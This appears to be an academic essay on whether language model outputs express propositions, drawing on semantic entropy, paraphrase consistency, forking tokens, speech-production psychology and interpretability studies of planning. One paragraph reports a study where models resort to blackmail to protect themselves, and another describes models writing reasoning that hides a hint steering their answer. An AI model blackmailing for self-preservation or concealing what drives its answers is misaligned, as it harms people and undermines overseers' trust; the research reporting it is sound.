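Hattiangadi and Schoubye say only that "many" language models are autoregressive. Diffusion language models are the main exception. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that the most common type starts with a row of blanks, called masks. The network predicts a token for every blank, the program keeps a few of the predictions, and the cycle repeats until no blanks are left. A second type, uniform-state diffusion, starts with random tokens and replaces them until the result reads like text. It can revise any token, whereas basic masked diffusion never changes a token after filling it in. Companies have released several diffusion models, including Inception's Mercury 2, NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion and Google's Gemma Diffusion. Most produce long texts in blocks, one after another from left to right. A block in Gemma Diffusion has 256 tokens, longer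 than many complete answers.

Masked diffusion models are still path-dependent, though the path no longer follows the order of the text. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, tracked when each token became permanent as three of these models solved mathematics problems at temperature zero. In 74% of its responses to competition problems, LLaDA-8B fixed its final answer before most of the reasoning that appears above it, so the remaining reasoning had to fit an answer that could no longer change. Making the model fill in its text roughly from left to right raised its accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The questions and the network were the same and no token was drawn at random, so the order alone changed some of the answers. Another model, Dream-7B, usually fixed its answer after the reasoning, so answering first is not a general feature of diffusion.

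The order in which positions are filled can also be a second source of randomness. Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, distinguish the usual temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, from a "position temperature", which controls how random the choice of the next position is. They call a token a fork if its value sharply limits which meanings the finished text can have. In one of their examples, the fork is the token that names which of two software libraries a program uses. A diffusion model that fills in its most confident tokens first may complete the body of the program early, which settles the library before the model reaches the fork. On their analysis, making the order more random restores the lost variety, but raising the usual temperature doesn't.

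Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, defines a stricter kind of path-dependence, in which the order of filling blanks changes the probability of the finished text. Suppose a model has to fill two blanks, one with a city and one with "inland" or "coastal". If it starts with the city, it picks "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and then "inland" with probability 0.9, so the finished text has probability 0.81. If it starts with the other blank, it picks "inland" with probability 0.7 and then "Canberra" with probability 0.99, which gives about 0.69. If both sets of numbers came from one distribution over complete texts, the chain rule would make the two results equal. Kim proves that an ideally trained model would have no such gap and attributes the gaps in real models to imperfect learning. An ordinary autoregressive model can't have this defect, because it uses only one order.

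Whether the argument applies to diffusion models depends on what path-dependence means. If it means committing to words from left to right with no chance to revise, the argument doesn't apply to Gemma Diffusion within each block. But according to Kuleshov and colleagues, Google made Gemma Diffusion by continuing to train an ordinary autoregressive Gemma model. It would be strange if the ability to go back and change a word were enough to give the retrained model's sentences content when the original's output was meaningless. If path-dependence means only that earlier choices constrain later ones, the argument applies to diffusion models, but also to a person revising a draft.

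Hattiangadi and Schoubye would almost certainly also deny that text expresses propositions when it comes from a diffusion model, a greedy model or a model with a fixed seed. They object that all these systems lack a state that has the right content and explains the words. A system could have or lack such a state regardless of the order in which it writes or how much randomness it uses.

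## Whether a model's varied answers share one content

The second half of premise 2 is about whole answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model can give "semantically heterogeneous, even inconsistent responses" to one question. Heterogeneous answers differ in content but may all be true, unless they are inconsistent. Strictly, meaningless sentences couldn't contradict each other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid this problem by calling sentences true or false "on their most natural interpretation", so the claim concerns the contents readers would ordinarily give the answers. Both sides can therefore accept the same measurements once they agree on when two answers have the same content.

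### When two sentences say the same thing

Suppose a user asks twice who wrote *Tom Sawyer*, and the model outputs "Mark Twain wrote it" the first time and "Samuel Clemens wrote it" the second. Twain was Clemens's pen name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's working assumption is that a proposition is a set of possible worlds. If a name refers to the same person in every world, as most philosophers now think, the two sentences are true in the same worlds and so express one proposition.

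Frege distinguished contents more finely. He held that two sentences express different "thoughts", his term for what sentences express, if someone who understands both could accept one and doubt the other. A reader who has never heard of the pen name could do that with these answers, so by Frege's test they differ in content.

In "On Saying That" (1968), the philosopher Donald Davidson tried to do without a shared entity by analysing the report "Galileo said that the earth moves" as two utterances. The reporter utters "the earth moves" and adds that something Galileo said makes the two of them "samesayers". Judging whether they are samesayers requires interpreting them both, so the judgement may depend on why someone wants to know. A librarian could fairly report either answer as "It said Mark Twain wrote it", but a teacher marking a quiz on pen names could not.

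Treating propositions as sets of possible worlds also gives an odd result in mathematics, because a true equation holds in every world and a false one in none. If a model multiplies 17 by 23 and gets 381 on Monday and 401 on Tuesday, both answers are false (the product is 391), so on this view the model has expressed the same proposition twice.

### Sorting answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of content agreement that researchers still use. They put each question to a model several times, usually ten. A second language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each entails the other. It takes the question into account, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?" For a question x, the probability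 of a group c is the total probability of the answers s in it, and semantic entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the groups c

If all the answers fall into one group, the entropy is zero. When a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, researchers can estimate the entropy from each group's share of the sampled answers.

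Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "Lyon" twice. Counting each distinct string separately gives shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a string entropy of 1.49 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and a semantic entropy of 0.72 bits. If the two "Lyon" answers had instead been "France's capital is Paris", the string entropy would still be 1.49 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

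*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives a real example with much less agreement. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. The shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options, and two answers drawn from them would match only 28% of the time. Yet in a single run the same model had given "D" a probability of nearly 1. A token that likely would have come up almost every time, so the five samples must have come from different settings, and a figure for agreement therefore describes a model only under particular settings.

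Two-way entailment is in principle the possible-worlds criterion, since two sentences that entail each other are true in the same worlds. In practice, a language model judges entailment in the context of a particular question, which is closer to Davidson's samesaying. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the choice of criterion matters. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "in 1998" or "on 1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method found two contents and classed the answer as unreliable. Someone who wanted only the year would consider the answers the same.

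For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. "1 October 1998" then matches "1998". But "3 May 1998" also matches "1998", and the two dates contradict each other, so the rule can't define when two answers have the same content.

### What the model knows

How much a model's answers agree in meaning depends heavily on whether it can answer the question correctly. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. When they compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, versus 69% for entropy over strings. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) compares four sizes of a Polish model. For familiar names, mean semantic entropy was 0.91 in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters)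 and 0.26 in the largest (11 billion). Entropy stayed high for obscure real names and invented ones.

These results bear on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's use of hallucinations as evidence of heterogeneity. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish several kinds of hallucination, and use "confabulation" for a false answer that is also arbitrary, in that another random draw might have changed it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need cases of this kind, such as a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

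Other false answers hardly vary. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The mean was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, so the model was almost as consistent when it was wrong. A hallucination is evidence of heterogeneity only if the model would also have answered the same question differently. True and false sentences on different subjects show only that the model makes mistakes.

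### Rewording and translating the question

Answers can also conflict without random sampling. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned sampling off and reworded the questions. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks discarded any that changed the meaning. The researchers then graded the answers of 13 models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table shows how often different wordings of one question led to different grades.

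| Model | School mathematics | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 16.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.1% | 29.7% |

The smallest model appears consistent on obscure facts only because it got essentially none of them right, and two different wrong answers receive the same grade. The grades can also exaggerate conflict, since a model that answers a question once and declines it once can get two different grades without contradicting itself. In mathematics, grading answers only as right or wrong amounts to the possible-worlds criterion, which treats all wrong answers as the same proposition. When Faghih and colleagues counted different wrong numbers separately, even the stronger models varied noticeably.

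These conflicts support Hattiangadi and Schoubye better than conflicts from sampling do. A user can't remove them by setting the temperature to zero, and nothing about the user's situation justifies them. But they are rarer, though not absent, in larger models and in models that reason before answering. Faghih and colleagues also found that a model that got the original wording wrong often answered at least one other wording correctly. They take this to show that the model had the knowledge but didn't retrieve it reliably. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since every extra wording gives the model another chance.

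Translating a question rewords it more drastically. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote in Swiss referendums, in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, but Llama did so on only 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%.

The significance of such a figure depends on how often answers would match by chance. GPT-5.4 voted yes 46% to 48% of the time in each language. If its answers in the four languages had been independent, they would all have matched on about 13% of the votes. Grok voted yes only 6% to 17% of the time, so independent answers would all have matched on about 61%. Grok's actual match rate of 83.3% is therefore much weaker evidence of a common content than it first appears.

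Factual answers vary across languages too. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled four open models repeatedly and found their answers "systematically unstable" from one language to another. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), larger models answered trivia questions more accurately, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

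Some variation between languages is legitimate. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) contrasts researchers who treat every difference as an error with those who want answers to suit the reader's language and culture. Someone who asks in Japanese which number to call for an ambulance probably needs a different answer from someone who asks in German. Such differences reflect sensitivity to context, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye explicitly set aside.

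### Where the answers part

Path-dependence matters most if a single token can change what the finished answer says. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such tokens in the output of GPT-3.5. They started with one greedy response to each question. At every position, they substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, and had the model complete the text 30 times. They extracted the final answers with another model and weighted them by probability to get the distribution of final answers still possible at each position. They then used a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in that distribution. Analysing each response took about a million tokens, so they used only about 30 questions per task.

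The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero for puzzles about coin flips to 63% for a task that required joining the last letters of four names. It was 7% for short stories with two permitted endings, 27% for school mathematics and 43% for a multiple-choice exam. The average over all seven tasks was about 29%.

Many of these forks occur where one would expect. One question required identifying an actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely final answer until the model's reasoning named someone. The greedy response then continued with "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, so choosing that token amounted to choosing a content. But in one mathematics problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by", neither of which bears on the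 solution.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used two later and smaller models and drew 200 continuations for each alternative token or sentence on 100 exam questions. At most positions the distribution of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly, and much of the apparent movement in smaller samples was noise. When an answer's true share is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 30 samples and 3.5 points with 200. They report jumps of at least 15 points from one step to the next in 35 questions, and of at least 20 points in 21.

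Forking tokens therefore seem to be rare, though neither experiment gives a rate per token. If each of those 35 questions had two forks and the responses averaged 100 tokens (both numbers are guesses), fewer than 1% of tokens would be forks. At other positions, a different token might change only the wording, or it might change the reasoning but not the answer. The experiments don't distinguish between these because they compare only final answers.

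In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences of models' written reasoning in a test scenario where models resort to blackmail to protect themselves. When they replaced a sentence with one of different content, the original idea often returned later in the text. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Statements of a plan were harder to remove and had more effect on the decision. When a plan returns in new words, different paths have led to the same content.

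In another of their experiments, a model received a multiple-choice question with a hint that favoured a wrong option, and wrote reasoning that didn't mention the hint. The researchers then added longer and longer portions of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint. In 40 such problems, the wrong answer usually became more likely gradually as the portions grew. Many small choices can therefore push a model towards an answer even when no single fork determines it.

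Stories leave more room for variation than questions do. A request for a story has no single right answer, so differences between stories are not a sign of confusion. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. Openings that made the nurse male led to more stories about same-sex couples. But sometimes the text began with a nurse "and his partner" and the continuation still made the nurse a woman. In those cases, the usual pattern of such stories influenced the content more than the tokens already in place.

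### From possible conflict to no shared content

With plain sampling, the conflicts that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe are possible at any temperature above zero, because an exponential is never zero and so every token has some probability. They would be possible even for a model that gave the right answer 999,999 times in a million, so the mere possibility of conflict doesn't distinguish such a model from one that guesses.

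With some common sampling settings, a model's answers to some questions cannot conflict. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, used nucleus sampling to keep only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 95%, the program always picks it, even at a temperature of 1.

To conclude that a model's answers share no content, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need to show that the answers agree no more often than chance. GPT-5.4's votes agreed far more often than that. A more accurate version of the second half of premise 2 is that a model's answers mostly agree on questions the model knows well and often conflict on questions it doesn't.

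This version supports a narrower conclusion than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, which covers every output. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief behind them. If that is right, a model that keeps changing its answer about the target of sotorasib has no stable belief about it, but this doesn't show that the model lacks one about the capital of France, where its answer stays the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the same mechanism produces both answers, so if a belief is missing in one case, it must be missing in the other. But a person uses the same brain to guess one quiz answer and to give another they know, so a shared mechanism doesn't imply that belief is missing in both cases.

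### Agreement and the statistics of text

A sceptic can accept that the answers agree but deny that a common content explains the agreement. "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" in a great deal of training text, so a model might repeat it without having any state that is about Paris. The two machines in the Canberra example show that no amount of agreement can refute this outright. But if a model only repeats familiar wordings, its answers should stop agreeing when the wording of the question changes. This sometimes happens, but much less often in larger models.

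Agreement between languages is a harder test, but a model could pass it by learning a fact separately from English text and from German text. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, so it separates pairs of answers that are both right from pairs that are both wrong. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it also judges correctly in another language, so being wrong in both languages doesn't count as consistency. Shared mistakes are more relevant to the dispute about content, because separate learning is a poor explanation for the same unusual mistake in two languages, unless that mistake is common in both bodies of text.

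The contrast between statistics and content may also be too sharp. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, treat two sentences as alike in meaning for a model if the same continuations are likely after both. "The meeting starts at three" and "The meeting begins at three" can both lead naturally to "so we should leave at half past two". For sentences u and v, the distance is

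d(u, v) = average of |log M(t | u) − log M(t | v)|

where M(t | u) is the average probability per token of the continuation t after u (a geometric mean), and the average runs over continuations sampled after both sentences. With 10 to 20 continuations per sentence, the results matched human judgments of similarity well. So the statistics a model learns can track sameness of meaning across different wordings. A sceptic can still say that the meaning in question is the meaning people give the sentences.

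Evidence from inside the network bears more directly on whether a common state lies behind the answers. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) tested models on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. When tested in other languages, models often failed to recall facts they had learned mainly from English, as the sceptic would expect. The researchers then trained models by rewarding consistent answers across languages. In a multilingual model, this improved recall even in languages left out of the training, and parts of the network became less specialised for particular languages. This suggests that the model was relying more on representations common to several languages. So far this is only an association, and researchers would still have to test it by altering those representations.

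## Whether content is settled before the words, in speakers and in models

According to Premise 1, a speaker has an attitude before she speaks, and that attitude selects her words. According to Premise 4, no such state lies behind a model's words. Both premises concern the order of events. Psychologists have studied this order in speakers for decades, mainly by timing speech and collecting speech errors. With models, researchers can also alter an internal state partway through a text and see whether the words change.

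### From thought to speech

On the standard account, which the psychologist Willem Levelt set out in *Speaking* (1989), a speaker starts with a message. When Anna tells her colleague that the meeting starts at three, her message has that content but isn't yet in English. She then selects words that fit it, such as "meeting" and "start", puts them in order with the right endings, retrieves their sounds, and pronounces them. Levelt also included a monitor that checks speech against the message, partly before the speech is audible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the same order in Sita's case, where she recalls the route and then puts it into words.

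Gary Dell's 1986 theory keeps these levels but lets them influence one another. In Dell's network, a word passes activation down to its sounds, and the sounds pass some of it back up to every word that contains them. A speaker who wants to say "cat" therefore activates "rat" through both its meaning and its sound. This would explain why people substitute words that resemble the target in both meaning and sound more often than chance predicts. Levelt and colleagues instead proposed that the monitor is more likely to miss such mistakes.

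Slips also show that speakers plan ahead. Someone who says "I left the briefcase in my cigar" instead of "I left the cigar in my briefcase" must have selected "briefcase" before its turn. Words that trade places usually belong to the same grammatical category and can be several words apart, while sounds that do so usually come from neighbouring words. The psychologist Merrill Garrett inferred that speakers settle the grammar of a stretch of speech before its sounds.

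The stretches are often short. In 2000, Zenzi Griffin and Kathryn Bock tracked the eyes of people describing drawings of simple events. The speakers typically looked at each thing a little under a second before naming it, so they were still preparing later words after they started talking. Speakers also reuse sentence structures they have recently encountered. Bock showed in 1986 that people who had just repeated a passive sentence were more likely to describe an unrelated picture in the passive. Using the passive changes the wording but not the proposition, as premise 1 allows.

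Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets (2002) tested how much of the content speakers have ready when they start talking. They gave people addition problems and asked for replies such as "The answer is fifty-eight". A speaker could save time by saying "The answer is" while still adding. Without time pressure, harder sums delayed the first word but didn't slow the words that followed, so people were finishing the sum before they spoke. Under a deadline, harder sums delayed the first word and also slowed the later ones, so people were doing some of the arithmetic while talking. A hurried person can be in much the same position as the model that has produced "The capital is" before the city is settled.

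In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that Levelt's account leaves the hardest step, deciding what to say, to a component whose workings it doesn't explain. He proposes that many words, phrases and half-formed things to say compete at once, and that message and wording take shape together. A phrase that happens to be available can affect what the speaker ends up saying, and speakers sometimes find out what they think by hearing themselves.

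An experiment by Andreas Lind, Lars Hall and colleagues (2014) suggests that people partly infer what they said from what they hear. Participants named the colours in which words were printed while hearing their own voices through headphones. The researchers occasionally replaced a word in real time with a recording of the same person saying a different one. With the best timing, speakers missed about two thirds of the replacements, and in 85% of those cases they took the inserted word to be their own. But they had looked at a colour and named it correctly before they heard the replacement. The result is therefore stronger evidence that speakers don't reliably know what they meant to say than that they had no message in mind before speaking.

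A defender of premise 1 can reply that a slip counts as a slip only by comparison with something the speaker meant. Dennett could answer that a speaker who hears "the briefcase in my cigar" can reject it as absurd without consulting any earlier message. That may be true of some corrections, but it doesn't explain how the speaker selected both nouns before the sentence went wrong, or why unhurried people finish adding before they say "The answer is". Premise 1 is defensible if it requires only that a speaker usually has the main content before the words that express it, but too strong if it requires a complete proposition before the first word.

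### Words that models plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by two conditions. An internal state must represent a particular later word or concept and cause the model to produce it, and the same state must also cause the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already have a state that will later cause it to produce "Austin", but this doesn't meet the second condition, because the next word would have been "is" anyway.

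Researchers often look for such states by training a transcoder, a second network that translates part of a model's activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each tends to respond to one concept. Researchers can switch a feature off or strengthen it and then let the model continue.

Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so those features had influenced the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

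Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that when Lindsey and colleagues injected a feature for another word in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems, either because their transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Since the model and the transcoder are proprietary, nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the whole experiment.

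Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance in open models. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model that picks "an" over the more common "a" seems to have already selected the noun. The two smallest models always picked "a". The 14-billion-parameter model picked "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the models in between did better as their size increased.

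The researchers found features for "accountant" inside the models that were active at the word "is". Switching off such features made "an" less likely where a model had correctly predicted it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed to predict it, while strengthening random features did not. The changes had almost no effect on sentences that called for "a", which a model can get right by default.

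Hanna and Ameisen argue against the possibility that the models had simply learned "an accountant" as a single unit. They point out that the models also chose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the next words are "is 1", a phrase unlikely to be stored as a unit. Injecting a planned noun into other texts often produced the noun but seldom the matching article, which is a weaker point in their evidence.

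*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies the same choice by training a probe to predict the word after the article from the model's internal state just before the article. Peak agreement was about 90% on a top-five measure, and the predictions were much worse at randomly chosen positions. But *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that a hidden state may reveal a future option because the model has worked out the option's consequences, because the state encodes facts about the situation, or because the probe learned to reconstruct the option. The interventions on the "accountant" features are therefore stronger evidence than the probe's predictions.

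### How far ahead

Studies of rhyme in open models appear to disagree. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan. They computed the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed Gemma2 9B's continuation of "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

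Two other studies found no such planning in small models. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No internal state representing "habit" had any effect until the model was about to write that word. In other small models, Jacopin replaced the whole internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

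Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced states at both the line break and the last word of the first line, in models with up to 70 billion parameters.

| Study | Models | Where a change redirected the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Mostly the last word of the first line |
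| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70B | Last word of the first line, and in Gemma-3-27B the line break |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B–2.6B | Just before the rhyme |

At the line break, only Gemma-3-27B behaved like Haiku. In its most sensitive layer, the replacement redirected the rhyme 63% of the time, with a wide margin of error (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at the line break, even though a probe could predict the coming rhyme from that position.

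Changing a model's state at "wing" is a lot like changing the word "wing" in the prompt. It shows that the model uses that word later, which it could do without having already chosen a rhyme. But the words in the middle of the line changed too, and Maar and colleagues have further evidence that these words prepare for the ending. When they removed the first line and the final rhyme and had the same model fill in the missing last word, it produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. So a small model may choose each word to lead towards a suitable final sound without first settling on "light".

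Large models don't always plan either. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets and found that they often identified a rhyme early but did not shape the line to reach it. In programming tasks, Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B planned some tokens and improvised others within the same answer. When it wrote code to sort a list by the second item of each pair, an internal state representing the later token "1" led it to insert a comma. When the researchers suppressed that state, the model closed the bracket instead and did not produce the "1".

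In ordinary text, models seem to plan only a short way ahead. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming tokens from a model's current state, and for the token eight places ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In the couplets, the rhyme was also about eight tokens past the line break, but the probes did far better. However, these probes test for a particular token, and Anna's eighth word would also be hard to predict if she had settled what to say but not how to word it. Failing to find a planned word is therefore weak evidence that no content has been settled.

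### One word with two senses, one sense in three languages

The single vector for "bat" that Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to exists only at the network's input. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Andy Coenen, Emily Reif and colleagues (2019) examined the vectors deeper in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They averaged the vectors for each labelled sense of an ambiguous word, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 out of 100 on a standard test, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense.

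BERT reads the words on both sides of a word, whereas a model that writes from left to right has only the words before it. If a text opens with "A bat is stuck in the window", nothing before "bat" indicates which kind it is. But if a user has just asked what is squeaking behind the curtain, the model's state at "bat" can reflect the question. A person who overheard only the sentence would be no better able to tell which kind was meant than the model without the question. Unlike the model, which has only text, Sita has seen the thing in the window.

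Separate vectors don't show that the model uses the difference between them. Lindsey and colleagues ran an intervention across languages, a kind of test that *PolyFact* lacks. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three, and other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in each language. One change to a shared state thus changed the content of the answer in the same way in all three languages.

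In the Spanish task in Hanna and Ameisen's study, models had to continue a sentence about a sea animal with eight tentacles, where the right article is "el" because "pulpo" (octopus) is masculine. The planning features Hanna and Ameisen found also responded to the English word "octopus". Such a feature can't supply the gender by itself, since English nouns have none. The models did worse on this task than on choosing between "a" and "an".

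Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without example sentences. The languages' rules often required text that would be very improbable in ordinary writing. The models' outputs shifted in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Repeating familiar word sequences can't explain these results, though the experiment doesn't show what the models' internal states do.

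### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot in the first player's role does not choose an object at the start. It generates answers that fit the earlier ones, and at any point a set of objects remains possible. If a user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

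People can play like this too. Dennett describes a party game in which a guest leaves the room, believing that someone will tell the others a dream, but nobody does. When the guest returns and asks about the dream, the others answer "yes" or "no" according to the last letter of the question, except where that would contradict an earlier answer. Their answers build up a detailed dream that nobody had in mind.

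Suppose a user in an ordinary chat writes "Think of a number, but don't tell me" and the model outputs "Done". The model cannot have made a hidden choice that varies from one run to the next. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that everything a model stores about a conversation is computed from its tokens. Every run that reaches "Done" with the same text is therefore in the same state. If some runs later name 3 and others 8, the difference must have arisen after "Done".

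Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran this test on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with ten numbered options. When told to choose secretly, the models later gave answers spread across all ten. But they could keep to a choice once it was in the text. When the prompt named the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. When a model sampled an option and that option was added to the text, its later answers matched the option about 99% of the time.

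Shkolnikov uses this result to criticise the conclusion that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, that the model's internal goal drifted during guessing games. They paused the games after every turn to ask which target the model had selected, and in nearly all games the reported target changed at least once. But if no target existed, there was nothing to drift, and each pause only revealed which option the model favoured after reading the latest question.

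Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from one to ten, then asked in separate conversations whether it was one, whether it was two, and so on. If a player has a number in mind and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, which means they almost always answered "no", whatever the number. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when it had three numbers to choose from and 0 when it had two.

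Their longer game is less conclusive. GPT-4o answered questions comparing its secret object with others on properties such as size and weight, and contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. Only 13.5% of the games reached 250 questions without a contradiction. But when the researchers stated the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5%, so most of the contradictions must have had a cause other than the lack of a fixed object.

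Consistent answers in a guessing game don't show that the host had chosen something to be guessed. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated games with five-digit numbers, comparing a host that chose a number at the start with one that only kept its answers compatible with some number. Guessers needed an average of 5.92 attempts against each. But when they played five games with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026, it contradicted itself in every game, starting between the fourth and seventh turns.

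A system can avoid the problem if it has somewhere private to write. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes agents with a private memory, and Kocakir and Ugurdag report that some of them were fully consistent at Hangman. Some newer models also keep their written reasoning between turns, and the secret could be stored there. Without such a record, the output "I've thought of a number" is a clear case for premise 4, because the model has no state with a particular number as its content. Most answers aren't like this. For example, the route from Jackson Heights to New York University doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, so a state that represents it could be the same in every run.

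### Words put in a model's mouth

If a model has settled on a word, it might be able to distinguish that word from one it didn't choose. Users can test this with a prefill, which is text they insert at the start of the model's answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 which word a certain sentence brought to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When they then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

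The researchers then repeated the test, but while the model was reading the sentence, they added its internal pattern for the inserted word. The model now called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the inserted word had no similar effect. So the model's answer depends partly on what it was representing before the word appeared, as one would expect if it were checking the word against an earlier intention. It could also be working out afresh which word it would have produced, with the added pattern influencing the result.

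Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied topics instead of single words. They sampled 50 responses to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". A chat-trained model produced its most common topic much more often than the base model, which had been trained only to predict text, produced its own. They describe the chat-trained model as committing to a topic before its first token. The model's state at that point is the same in every run for the same request, so this commitment can only be a preference that all the runs share. If one run in 50 is about a different food, that topic was not settled before sampling began.

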